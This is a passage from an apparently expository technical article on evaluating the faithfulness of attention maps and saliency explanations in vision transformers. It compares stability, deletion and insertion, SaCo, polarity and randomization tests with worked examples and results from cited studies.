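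Kurek and colleagues couldn't verify the proof of a second theorem, about how much noise is enough, so they replaced the theorem. The inequality sign in their replacement seems to be reversed, because the printed version sets an upper limit on the noise, while its proof requires the noise to exceed two lower limits.

Because the definition emphasizes only stability, they would rather call such a model a robust vision transformer. They contrast the definition with three criteria (proximity, connectedness and stability) from a paper on counterfactual explanations. Such explanations describe how an input would have to change to get a different answer, so the criteria aren't a natural standard for attention maps. The objection is sound without them, as the example of the model that always answers "cat" shows.

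### A map that never moves

The simplest counterexample is a map that is bright in the center and fades toward the edges, whatever the image shows. Input noise doesn't change this map, so the Pearson correlation and SSIM between the maps before and after noise are always 1, although the map contains no information about the model. It can look convincing because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. In the photographs that *Does Explainability Transfer?* used, the rectangle around the object covered 59% of the image on average, so a random point would land inside it more than half the time.

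Some real maps come close to this. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* examined classifiers that recognize defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. Grad-CAM on ResNet18, a convolutional network with added attention modules, put nearly the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, for all nine classes. The average rank correlation between the maps and the defective pixels was 0.04 for this network and 0.02 for DenseNet121, another convolutional network, compared with 0.32 for rollout on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer.

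The audit also ran a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the probability of the predicted class. Lower scores are better. The stability scores are cosine similarities averaged over three training runs, and the deletion scores come from one run:

| Model and map | Average stability | Deletion, pixels set to zero | Deletion, pixels blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.891 | 0.544 | 0.681 |
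| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.834 | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.893 | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.845 | 0.221 | 0.693 |

DenseNet121 had the highest median stability, about 0.99, but the worst (highest) deletion score when the researchers set pixels to zero. Rollout had a lower median stability, about 0.93, and a deletion score less than half as high. Rollout may have been less stable partly because its maps correctly followed the defect. The researchers rotated and shifted the wafers but didn't move the maps back before comparing them, so a map that followed the defect scored lower. The paper suggests that DenseNet121's maps may be stable because they consistently highlight the same irrelevant region.

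Blurring the pixels changed the order, with ResNet18 first and the two transformers last. According to the paper, this may be because the model can still recognize a blurred defect, which would penalize a map that found the defect precisely. The audit therefore can't show which map is the most faithful, but it does give a reason to doubt the stable Grad-CAM maps. RISE, which hides random parts of the image, achieved a deletion score of 0.130 on DenseNet121 with pixels set to zero, so some pixels mattered far more than the ones Grad-CAM had highlighted. RISE has an advantage because it hides pixels by setting them to zero, as the test does, but the gap between RISE and Grad-CAM is large.

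A map can also be stable because it is nearly flat. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, rollout produced flat maps for ViT-B/16 and was the most stable of 13 methods, but it had the lowest faithfulness estimate, −0.120. This estimate measures how well a map's scores match the drop in the model's output from removing pixels. On a similar measure based on removing random sets of pixels, rollout scored −0.023.

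RISE was the second most stable method, with a max-sensitivity of 0.186, and its maps were even flatter. Yet it had the highest faithfulness estimate, 0.089. A flat map can still rank the pixels well because small differences in value are enough to order them. Across the 13 methods, the published scores give a rank correlation of only 0.18 between stability and the faithfulness estimate. Without rollout it rises to 0.50, but with so few methods neither value is reliably different from zero.

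The faithfulness scores are weak evidence. Across all the models in the benchmark, the methods did not differ significantly on the measure that uses random sets of pixels (*p* = 0.57), and their differences on the faithfulness estimate narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.055). Rollout's slightly negative scores therefore don't prove that it is unfaithful, though they show that its exceptional stability brought no measurable advantage in faithfulness.

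### Attention without contribution

A second counterexample comes from the attention mechanism itself. A token whose value vector is zero adds nothing to a head's output, however large its weight:

| Patch | Attention weight | Value vector | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | 0.06 | (10, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| 3 | 0.04 | (0, 5) | (0, 0.2) |

The attention map highlights patch 1, but the head's whole output comes from the other two patches. If noise moves 0.02 of the weight from patch 1 to patch 2, the Pearson correlation between the original and noisy maps is 0.9998, but the first number in the output rises by a third, from 0.6 to 0.8. The map barely changes even though the head's output changes substantially.

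Patch 1 still affects the output, because it takes up weight that would otherwise go to the other patches. Removing it before the softmax would raise the other patches' weights to 0.6 and 0.4 and make the output ten times as large. Whether the patch matters therefore depends on how it is removed. Even so, the map doesn't show where the head got its information.

Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, measured something similar in a fake-voice detector that combines handcrafted acoustic measurements with WavLM, a large speech model. The detector's attention map has 6 rows, one for each group of measurements, and 13 columns, one for each WavLM layer, so it shows which layers the detector draws on rather than which parts of the recording.

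The average map was extremely stable when Won resampled the test recordings 200 times. The resulting maps had an average rank correlation of 0.993, and the same cell was brightest in all of them.

Won tested faithfulness by setting one layer at a time to zero within the attention mechanism and measuring how much the error rate rose. For replayed recordings of real voices, zeroing layers with more attention tended to raise the error rate more (a rank correlation of 0.62, *p* = 0.03). Won found no evidence of this relation for synthetic speech (−0.28, *p* = 0.35).

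Another experiment suggests why. When Won removed the entire contribution of the handcrafted measurements, the error rate rose from 2.00% to 2.76% for replayed recordings but fell from 2.19% to 1.52% for synthetic speech. The attention weights had been steadily directing information that made the classifier slightly worse at detecting synthetic speech. Won explains that the weights determine how a model mixes information, while later parts of the model determine how much the mixture affects the decision.

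The study covers only thirteen layers, and the approximate 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.1 to 0.9 for replayed recordings and −0.7 to 0.3 for synthetic speech. Won also measured the stability of an average over many recordings, which is naturally much steadier than the map of one recording under noise.

### A correct explanation that flips

A correct explanation can also change completely while the output stays the same. For example, the model *f* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂) returns the larger of two inputs. Changing the inputs from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51) leaves the output at 0.51, but the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Both gradients are correct, because only the larger input affects the output. Yet the Pearson correlation between them is −1, the lowest possible score.

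With only two values, *r* must be 1, −1 or undefined, so it exaggerates the change. But if the two inputs were patches in a map of 196 and the other 194 had a gradient of zero, *r* would still be only −0.005, which is almost no correlation.

A stable explanation of this model would have to give up some accuracy. For example, if SmoothGrad adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input, its averaged gradient changes only slightly, from about (0.53, 0.47) to (0.47, 0.53). But this gradient suggests that both inputs affect the output about equally, when only one of them does at each point. The averaged gradient correctly describes a different model, which averages the original model's output over the same noise.

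Whether the correct explanation flips also depends on what it is supposed to measure. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in an input, while SHAP measures the effect of the input's presence. If a missing input counts as zero, the SHAP scores barely change, from (0.26, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.26). These scores are also correct, because either input alone would produce an output of at least 0.50.

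Image models can switch evidence in the same way. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* that after a photograph is flipped or rotated, a model may predict the same class but rely on a different or irrelevant region. When this happens, a faithful map should change to show it.

### When stability is necessary

These examples lead to a precise condition. Write *c(x)* for the correct explanation, in whichever sense of importance the tester has chosen, and *M(x)* for the map. If the map is within a distance *e* of the correct explanation for both images, then

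$$\|M(x) - M(x')\| \le 2e + \|c(x) - c(x')\|$$

If the correct explanations are close together and the maps are far apart, *e* must be large, so at least one map is inaccurate. Stability is therefore necessary for faithfulness when the correct explanation is stable. The correct explanation can change even when the predicted class and probabilities don't, as the maximum function shows. If the correct explanation is a gradient, it is stable if the model curves very little between the two images. A tester who can't show that the correct explanation is stable doesn't know whether an unstable map is wrong or reflects a real change in how the model produces its output.

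Stability does not guarantee faithfulness, because the inequality sets no lower limit on the distance between the maps. Even if *M(x)* and *M(x′)* are identical, *e* can be arbitrarily large.

The condition also shows how little a low score proves. It holds for angles as well as distances, and if one shifts every map to an average of zero, the correlation between two maps is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose that the correct explanations for the two images correlate at 0.99, which puts them about 8.1° apart. Two uncorrelated maps are 90° apart, so at least one of them must be (90° − 8.1°)/2, or about 40.9°, or more from its correct explanation. The table shows what the correlation between the two maps then implies about the less accurate one:

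| Correlation between the two maps | Highest possible correlation of the less accurate map with the correct explanation |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.996 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.76 |

Even two completely uncorrelated maps could each be fairly accurate. That is the best case, and real maps may be much worse, but a low stability score alone can't show that they are. A score of 0.95 is compatible with anything from near-perfect accuracy to a map close to the inverse of the correct one.

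### Training for stability

Stability depends partly on the model. *EvalAttAI* tested whether training a model to resist noise also makes its explanations more faithful, using small photographs and three sets of medical images. It compared an ordinary convolutional network, the same network trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian version that represents uncertainty in its own parameters. The Bayesian network did consistently better than the others when combined with plain gradients, but the paper concludes that, in general, robust models may not be more explainable, even though their maps look more plausible.

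The paper measures faithfulness by adding a faint copy of the map to the image, in several steps, and recording how quickly the model's accuracy falls. It treats a map as more faithful if accuracy falls faster. This avoids the unnatural images that result from deleting pixels, but it favors gradient maps, because the gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change affects the model's output most. Attention maps have no negative values, so they can only make pixels brighter in this test, and a poor result might mean only that brighter patches have little effect on the model.

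The best evidence that stability and faithfulness can improve together comes from Jiao and colleagues. They divide an image into 16 regions and search for the few that best support the model's prediction. At each step, the search tries out candidate regions, shows the model the regions chosen so far, and picks the candidate that helps most. They then flip the image and train the model so that the same search would choose the matching regions in the same order. The results on 100 ImageNet classes were:

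| Model | Training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Baseline | 93.6% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| ViT-B/16 | Search-based | 93.3% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |
| ViT-L/16 | Baseline | 92.2% | 0.15 | 0.431 | 0.140 |
| ViT-L/16 | Search-based | 91.9% | 0.23 | 0.549 | 0.021 |

Stability here is the overlap between the highlighted regions before and after flipping, with a penalty for very large regions. The insertion test adds regions to a blank image, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and measures how quickly the prediction recovers.

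The improvement is large, but the training targets almost exactly what these tests measure. It trains the model to recognize an object from a few regions on a blank background, as in the insertion test, and to give the correct class a low score when those regions are missing, as in the deletion test. Part of the gain may therefore come from the model's exposure to incomplete images during training. Agreement with the object's location improved less consistently on maps from Grad-ECLIP, a method that the training didn't use. The manuscript's numbers may also change, because it still contains drafting notes, including one to verify the name of a metric.

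Two older training methods, which reward agreement between gradient-based maps of an image and its altered copies, offer a more informative comparison. On ViT-B/16, neither raised the stability of the search-based maps (0.14 and 0.13), and both lowered the insertion score (to 0.427 and 0.410). The deletion score improved to 0.100 with one and worsened greatly, to 0.313, with the other. Jiao and colleagues attribute such failures to the maps, arguing that training a map to be consistent needn't make the model's reasoning consistent if the map doesn't reflect what the model relies on.

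## Tests of whether the map drives the prediction

The noise test leaves the highlighted regions in place, so it can't show whether the model needs them. Testing faithfulness takes a stronger intervention, such as removing parts of the image, altering the attention weights or randomizing the model's learned weights. The tester then checks whether the prediction or the map changes as it should if the map is faithful.

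### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (2018), which introduced the explanation method of that name, also proposed two tests that are now standard. The deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the patches by their map scores, highest first.
2. Run the model on the full image and record the probability of the predicted class.
3. Replace the highest-ranked patches with a filler, such as black, and record the probability again.
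4. Continue down the ranking until no patch is left, and compute the area under the curve of probability against the share of the image removed.

The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the patches in the same order. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly under deletion, which gives a small area, and rise quickly under insertion, which gives a large one. For probabilities *p*₀ to *p<sub>n</sub>* at *n* equal steps, the area is

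$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{p_0}{2} + p_1 + \dots + p_{n-1} + \frac{p_n}{2}\right)$$

Suppose a photograph of a sparrow has four regions: the head, the wing, the branch and the sky. The model gives "sparrow" a probability of 0.10 when all four are missing. The head and the wing each add 0.40 to that probability, and the branch and the sky add nothing.

| Order in the map | Probabilities under deletion | Deletion area | Insertion area |
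|---|---|---|---|
| Head, wing, branch, sky | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Sky, branch, wing, head | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A random order averages 0.50 on both tests.

The insertion and deletion tests can disagree when the evidence is redundant. If the head or the wing alone is enough for a probability of 0.90, a map that ranks the head first and the wing last scores 0.80 on both tests. This is the best possible insertion score, because the head is enough on its own, and the worst possible deletion score, because the probability stays high until the wing is removed at the end.

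Real methods can also do well on one test and badly on the other. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) compares nine methods on 200 photographs of birds. It reports the area under each test's curve as a percentage of the model's confidence in the full image. B-cos ViT, a transformer with built-in explanations, had the second-best deletion score (14.7) and the worst insertion score (36.9). The paper also measures how stable the maps are under small input changes. One method's maps had a Spearman correlation of 97.5% but a deletion score of 30.8, while Grad-CAM had a correlation of 93.9% and the best deletion score, 9.1. Across the nine methods, the rank correlation between stability and success on either test is about 0.35, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few methods.

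Insertion scores can also be better for maps that highlight irrelevant pixels. Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh (2026), in *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, trained a model to detect four kinds of eye lesion, with a separate attention map for each. They compared versions trained with and without a penalty that pulls each map toward its lesion. For every lesion type, deletion scores were better with the penalty. But for hard exudates, and for hemorrhages on one dataset, insertion scores were better without it, even though those maps covered less of the lesions. Up to 24% of the first pixels restored from those maps lay outside the retina, compared with about 1% with the penalty. For hard exudates, the model trained without the penalty also gave a higher probability on the blurred image, before any pixels were restored.

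Such differences in confidence make it harder to compare models. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), pruned transformers did better than the original when the score was the gain over a random order, but worse when it was the insertion area divided by the model's confidence.

### What to put in place of a patch

Training photographs rarely contain black squares. When a tester adds them to an image, the predicted probability may fall because the image no longer resembles the training data, regardless of what the squares cover. The choice of filler can change the test result, as it did in the wafer audit.

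Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the effect of the filler on breast MRI scans. Their vision transformer sorted scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They ran the deletion test with four ways of removing a patch. Black and white were values 10 standard deviations below and above the mean, outside the range of the test scans. Minimum intensity was the darkest value in each scan. Attention masking left the pixels alone but blocked the patch from the transformer's attention computation. These are the deletion areas, where lower is better:

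| Map | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored within 0.01 of a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse than random, although it was clearly better than random with attention masking. A model that gives the same output for every scan averages exactly 1/3 over three classes, so areas of about 0.35 suggest that black patches made the predictions uninformative almost immediately, wherever they were placed.

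Poolpol and colleagues attribute the failure to fixed-intensity replacement in general, but their white patches also had a fixed intensity and still separated the best maps from a random order. They prefer attention masking because it removes a patch completely without adding artificial pixels. As a side effect, the softmax redistributes the blocked patch's share of attention among the remaining patches.

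Under attention masking, the last layer's attention scored 0.407 and rollout 0.413 (lower is better), so both did better than random. Neither map depends on the predicted class. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM over the three classes, its score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which suggests that its lead over attention came from class information. The study used one model, which was 57% accurate, and 116 test scans, so its ranking of the methods may not carry over to other models.

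*Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested nine fillers on a vision transformer using 6,000 explanations. It concludes that deletion depends too much on the filler to be reliable and that insertion is only slightly more stable.

As with stability, good scores mean less when a method has optimized for them. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, trains a network to produce maps that do well on deletion and insertion. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that, for the transformer DeiT-Small, attributions optimized without constraints made the model predict the target class even from an all-black image in 99.5% of cases, so the evidence came from the attribution itself. With constraints on the model's internal activations, the rate was 0.1%.

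### Matching scores to effects

The deletion test removes patches cumulatively, so it never measures what a low-ranked patch does by itself. A tester can instead remove each region alone, record the drop in probability *d<sub>j</sub>*, and correlate the drops with the map scores. This fails for the sparrow with redundant evidence because removing any one region leaves the probability unchanged. All four drops are zero, so the correlation is undefined.

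Wu and colleagues developed a related measure, the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo). It divides the pixels into *K* groups of equal size, from the highest map scores to the lowest. It replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value and records the drop in probability. Then it compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total score *s* also causes at least as large a drop, the difference in scores counts in the map's favor, and otherwise it counts against it:

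$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \pm (s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)}$$

For example, take three groups with total scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 that cause drops of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.05. The first group has the highest score and causes the largest drop, so its score differences with the other two, 0.3 and 0.5, are added. The second group scores higher than the third but causes a smaller drop, so their difference of 0.2 is subtracted. The result is 0.6 out of a possible 1.0. Random scores would give a result of 0 on average.

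Wu and colleagues applied SaCo and four common removal metrics to ten explanation methods, using three vision transformers and three datasets. On the common metrics, random scores did about as well as established methods and beat some, including Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method. One of their examples suggests why. Removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the probability by more than 0.9 whether the pixels were ranked by a good map, raw attention or random scores, so the remaining steps could add little difference between them.

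SaCo's rank correlation with the common metrics was 0.18 to 0.22, while those metrics correlated with each other at 0.48 on average. Wu and colleagues conclude that SaCo measures something the others don't. A low correlation alone doesn't show which measure is right, but the result for random scores is a good reason to distrust the common ones.

SaCo's scores depend on the number of groups:

| Map | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
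|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| ATTCAT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

Raw attention matches ATTCAT, a method that combines attention with gradients, when there are 5 groups, but raw attention scores less than half as high as ATTCAT when there are 20. With 10 groups, adding gradients to the last layer's attention raised its score from 0.18 to 0.38, so the class information missing from raw attention matters a lot on this measure.

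SaCo still covers patches with a filler, although only one group at a time. Sink patches are also a problem, because if one patch holds most of the attention, comparisons with its group get nearly all the weight, and the score depends little on the order of the other groups.

### Regions that suppress the prediction

Attention weights can't be negative, so an attention map has no way to mark evidence against the predicted class. In a photograph of a cat beside a dog, the patches on the dog may lower the probability of "cat" and still receive a lot of attention. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu and colleagues proposed a test for such cases:

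1. Find the feature *x*\* with the largest explanation weight *w*, ignoring its sign.
2. Remove it and measure the change in confidence, Δ*C* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *x*\*).
3. Count a violation if *w* and Δ*C* have opposite signs.

For raw attention, a violation means that removing the most-attended feature made the model more confident. These are the shares of violations for attention and for three ways of combining it with its gradient:

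| Explanation | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × sign of the gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Attention × size of the gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Removing a feature with no real effect would raise the confidence about as often as it lowered it, so choosing a feature arbitrarily could produce a value not far from 0.40.

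Liu and colleagues emphasize the sign of the gradient, but its size helped at least as much. Multiplying by the sign leaves the top feature the same, so it helps only by labeling that feature correctly. Because the size is never negative, multiplying by it must help by changing which feature is on top. Raw attention also did well on two common removal metrics in models where its violation rate was about 40%. Those metrics remove many features at once, which can hide the effect of the top one.

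A noise test can't detect suppression, where a patch lowers the class score, because it compares only attention maps. Suppose three patches have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the class score is the weighted sum of their values, −2, 5 and 1. The score is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.4. If the first patch's value were +2 instead, the score would be 2.8, but the attention map would be the same, as would its Pearson correlation and SSIM with any noisy copy.

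Removing the first patch's contribution changes the score to 1.6 in both cases, up from 0.4 in one and down from 2.8 in the other, so the polarity test would distinguish the two cases. But if the tester blocks the patch and rescales the other weights to 0.75 and 0.25, the score rises to 4.0 in both cases. A patch that supports the class, but less than the others do, then looks like a suppressor. Liu and colleagues averaged over three removal methods, which reduces the dependence on any one method but doesn't show which is correct.

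As one remedy, *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) proposes a map with positive and negative values for vision transformers. Its test removes all 196 patches one by one, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and subtracts the area under the first curve from the area under the second. On ImageNet, the signed map scored 0.38 and attention rollout scored 0.27. On a two-class task, they scored 0.46 and 0.15.

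### Changing the attention weights

Removing pixels tests the map together with everything the model does before and after the attention layer. Keeping the input fixed and changing the attention weights tests the map more directly. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, did this with text classifiers that read the words in both directions with a recurrent network and then applied one attention layer. They ran three experiments.

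"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. For movie reviews, Kendall's rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with the effect of leaving out words. For posts about hockey and baseball, neither correlation was above 0.14. A second test shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. The output often barely changed, even when one word had held a large weight. A third test searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was," but the prediction was the same.

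This is possible because attention only mixes the vectors it receives. If the recurrent network spreads the same information across all the words, their vectors are similar and almost any mixture gives the same result. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients for movie reviews rose to about 0.65. As expected, shuffling the weights also changed predictions considerably for patients with diabetes, where a few words in the medical notes are decisive.

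Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the others and checked whether the predicted class changed. Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but for 84% to 90% of the documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. They then removed items in order of attention weight or gradient until the decision changed. In models that did not mix information between words, attention did about as well as gradients or better. In every model that did, the documents where the gradient order changed the decision sooner outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. This is discouraging for vision transformers, where patches exchange information in every layer before the last.

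Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the conclusion drawn from the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the model that computes attention, so no actual model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

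They checked first whether the models needed attention at all. On news articles, a model with equal weights for every word had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights. Such data can't settle the question, because attention that the model doesn't need won't explain its predictions. They then gave fixed weights to a simple classifier that saw each word in isolation. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this classifier too. It received weights from the original model and from an adversary, a complete model trained to make similar predictions with different attention:

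| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were useful. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks but just as good on anemia, so two different attention patterns were equally informative there. The experiment shows that attention contains information about which words matter in general, but not that the weights describe how the original model reached a particular decision.

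Recent papers still disagree about whether attention explains predictions, but they agree more on how to test it. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends attention as a partial explanation by removing the most-attended sentences from legal cases and checking the predictions. *Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) treats a change in attention as insufficient evidence that the model's output has changed, and measures the output separately. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes the dispute as one reason researchers moved from viewing attention to intervening on individual heads.

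In a case close to the noise test, *STAR* (2026) alters the internal vectors of a robot-control model while the input stays the same. The attention maps in three late layers looked much the same before and after, and the share of attention on the target object hardly changed. A similarity score would not have revealed the change inside the model.

### Randomizing the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the weight-randomization check, the tester scrambles the model's weights, which should change the map. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the layers from the output down to the input, gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals, did not change, and the outline of a bird was still visible in its map after they had randomized several blocks. In the second test,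 the tester trains another model on shuffled labels, which should also change the map.

A map that is always bright in the center fails this test because its similarity to the original stays at 1 after the parameters are randomized. For comparison, *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.28 and an overlap of 0.04 for its own method after randomizing every parameter.

The result can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared a vision transformer's built-in map before and after full randomization. The overlap between the top 10% of patches fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, and the rank correlation became negative. Cosine similarity stayed at 0.963, which on its own would suggest a clear failure, but it was high only because the maps were smooth and had no negative values.

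Passing doesn't make a map faithful, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, and random noise passes easily, as the theorem on SSIM implies. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder and colleagues add an argument about the opposite error, in which a good map appears to fail. Split the model into lower layers *φ*, which keep their weights, and upper layers *g*, which become random:

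$$f(x) = g(\phi(x))$$

If *φ* doesn't respond to a patch of plain grass, no choice of *g* can make the output depend on it. A faithful map should score the grass low before and after randomization, so the two maps should remain partly alike.

Strong signals from *φ* also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of signals, one group is at least five times as strong as the other, and each is summed with random weights. If the strong group's total is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it at most about 6% of the time. Connections that skip layers preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a convolutional network with such connections, its 1,000 class scores remained significantly correlated with the originals. Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did poorly under randomization, but they beat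 several gradient methods when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring regions and measured the drop in the output.

Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized only the last three layers of a network and found an SSIM of about 0.45 to 0.56 for its maps. That could mean the maps are partly insensitive to the model, or that they correctly reflect the layers that hadn't changed.

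The argument also applies to vision transformers, because they have residual connections. With rollout, there is also the problem that a change in the last layer may barely affect the map. A tester should therefore randomize the whole model and treat the result only as a pass or a fail.

### Which test exposes which failure

| Failure that a noise test misses | Test | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
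| The map is the same whatever the model has learned | Randomizing all weights | The map hardly changes |
| The highlighted patches don't matter to the output | Deletion and insertion | The map does no better than a random order |
| The sizes of the scores don't match the effects | SaCo | The coefficient is near zero or negative |
| The top patch counts against the predicted class | Polarity test | Removing the patch raises the probability |
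| The pattern of attention makes no difference | Shuffling the attention weights | The output stays the same |

None of these tests establishes what counts as removing a patch, and the choice can change the result for a sink patch. Blacking out its pixels may barely affect the prediction because they show plain background, while blocking its token may affect it a lot because the model has stored information about the whole image there. Both results can be correct, since the first measures reliance on the patch's pixels and the second measures reliance on the information stored in its token.

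Redundant evidence also remains a problem. When either the head or the wing is enough for the prediction, the correct explanation is "one or the other," which a map with one number per patch can't show. Any ranking of the two is arbitrary, so a poor score may reflect the limits of heat maps in general rather than an error in the map being tested.

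## Controls and a worked audit

Whether a correlation of 0.96 is high depends on what other maps score under the same procedure. A tester can find out by running controls, which either score maps that can't explain the prediction or make a change that should alter the map.

### Maps of different images

The cheapest control compares the maps of different images with each other. Two hundred images give 19,900 pairs, and the tester already has all the maps. Write *r*<sub>noise</sub> for the average correlation between an image's map and the map of its noisy copy, and *r*<sub>cross</sub> for the average correlation between maps of different images. If *r*<sub>cross</sub> is 0.90, the map of an unrelated photograph would score almost as well as the noisy copy. A corrected score takes this into account:

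$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{noise}} - r_{\text{cross}}}{1 - r_{\text{cross}}}$$

With *r*<sub>noise</sub> = 0.96 and *r*<sub>cross</sub> = 0.90, the corrected score is (0.96 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = 0.60. The score would be 1 if the noise didn't change the map, and 0 if the noisy copy's map were no closer to the original map than another photograph's map is.

Suppose 90% of each map's variance comes from a pattern that all the maps share, such as a sink patch in the same corner, and 10% is specific to the image. If noise replaces some of the image-specific part with unrelated variation, *r*<sub>noise</sub> is 0.90 plus the portion of the remaining 0.10 that survives. A score of 0.96 then means that 60% of the image-specific variance survived.

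The correction magnifies errors. When *r*<sub>cross</sub> is 0.90, an error of 0.01 in *r*<sub>noise</sub> shifts the corrected score by 0.10. Faithful maps can also resemble each other because the images do. Chest X-rays show the lungs in roughly the same place, so faithful maps of two patients may be very similar. Computing *r*<sub>cross</sub> separately for pairs with the same predicted class and pairs with different predicted classes helps show how much of the resemblance comes from the subject matter.

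*Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), a study of how models refer to objects in unusual scenes, removes the shared pattern directly. Its vision transformer attended to the same tokens in many images, so the researchers subtracted the dataset's average map from each image's map and set negative values to zero, which discards the patches that received less attention than usual. If the negative values were kept, correlating the subtracted maps before and after noise would give roughly the corrected score.

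### A fixed center map

A map that is always bright in the middle has a perfect stability score, so its main use in an audit is to check the other tests. If this map does well on one of them, a good score on that test doesn't show that a method has found anything about the model.

In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) included a center map when they compared explanation methods for a video classifier. In 300 clips of people handling objects, they checked how often each map's brightest point fell inside a box around a hand or object. The center map succeeded in 70% of frames, the same as integrated gradients and slightly more than the 66% for Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. The best method reached 90%.

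The center map also did better than chance on a faithfulness test. Trędowicz and colleagues subtracted the deletion area from the insertion area, so higher values are better. When they ranked the patches within each frame, the center map scored 0.101 on these videos, compared with −0.031 for a random map and 0.205 for integrated gradients. On a collection of instructional videos, the center map scored only 0.009. A random order is therefore too weak a baseline for datasets where the subject is usually in the middle.

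In another control, they fed the classifier pure noise, which contains nothing to explain. On 40 noise clips, one method's frame scores had a correlation of −0.72 with frame position, so earlier frames tended to score higher. For image models, averaging the maps of many noise images would reveal any similar bias toward certain patches.

### An edge map of the input

The corrected score can't detect a map that depends on the image but not on the model. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces a different map for every photograph, and faint noise hardly changes these maps. If they score 0.99 under noise and 0.15 between images, the corrected score is 0.99.

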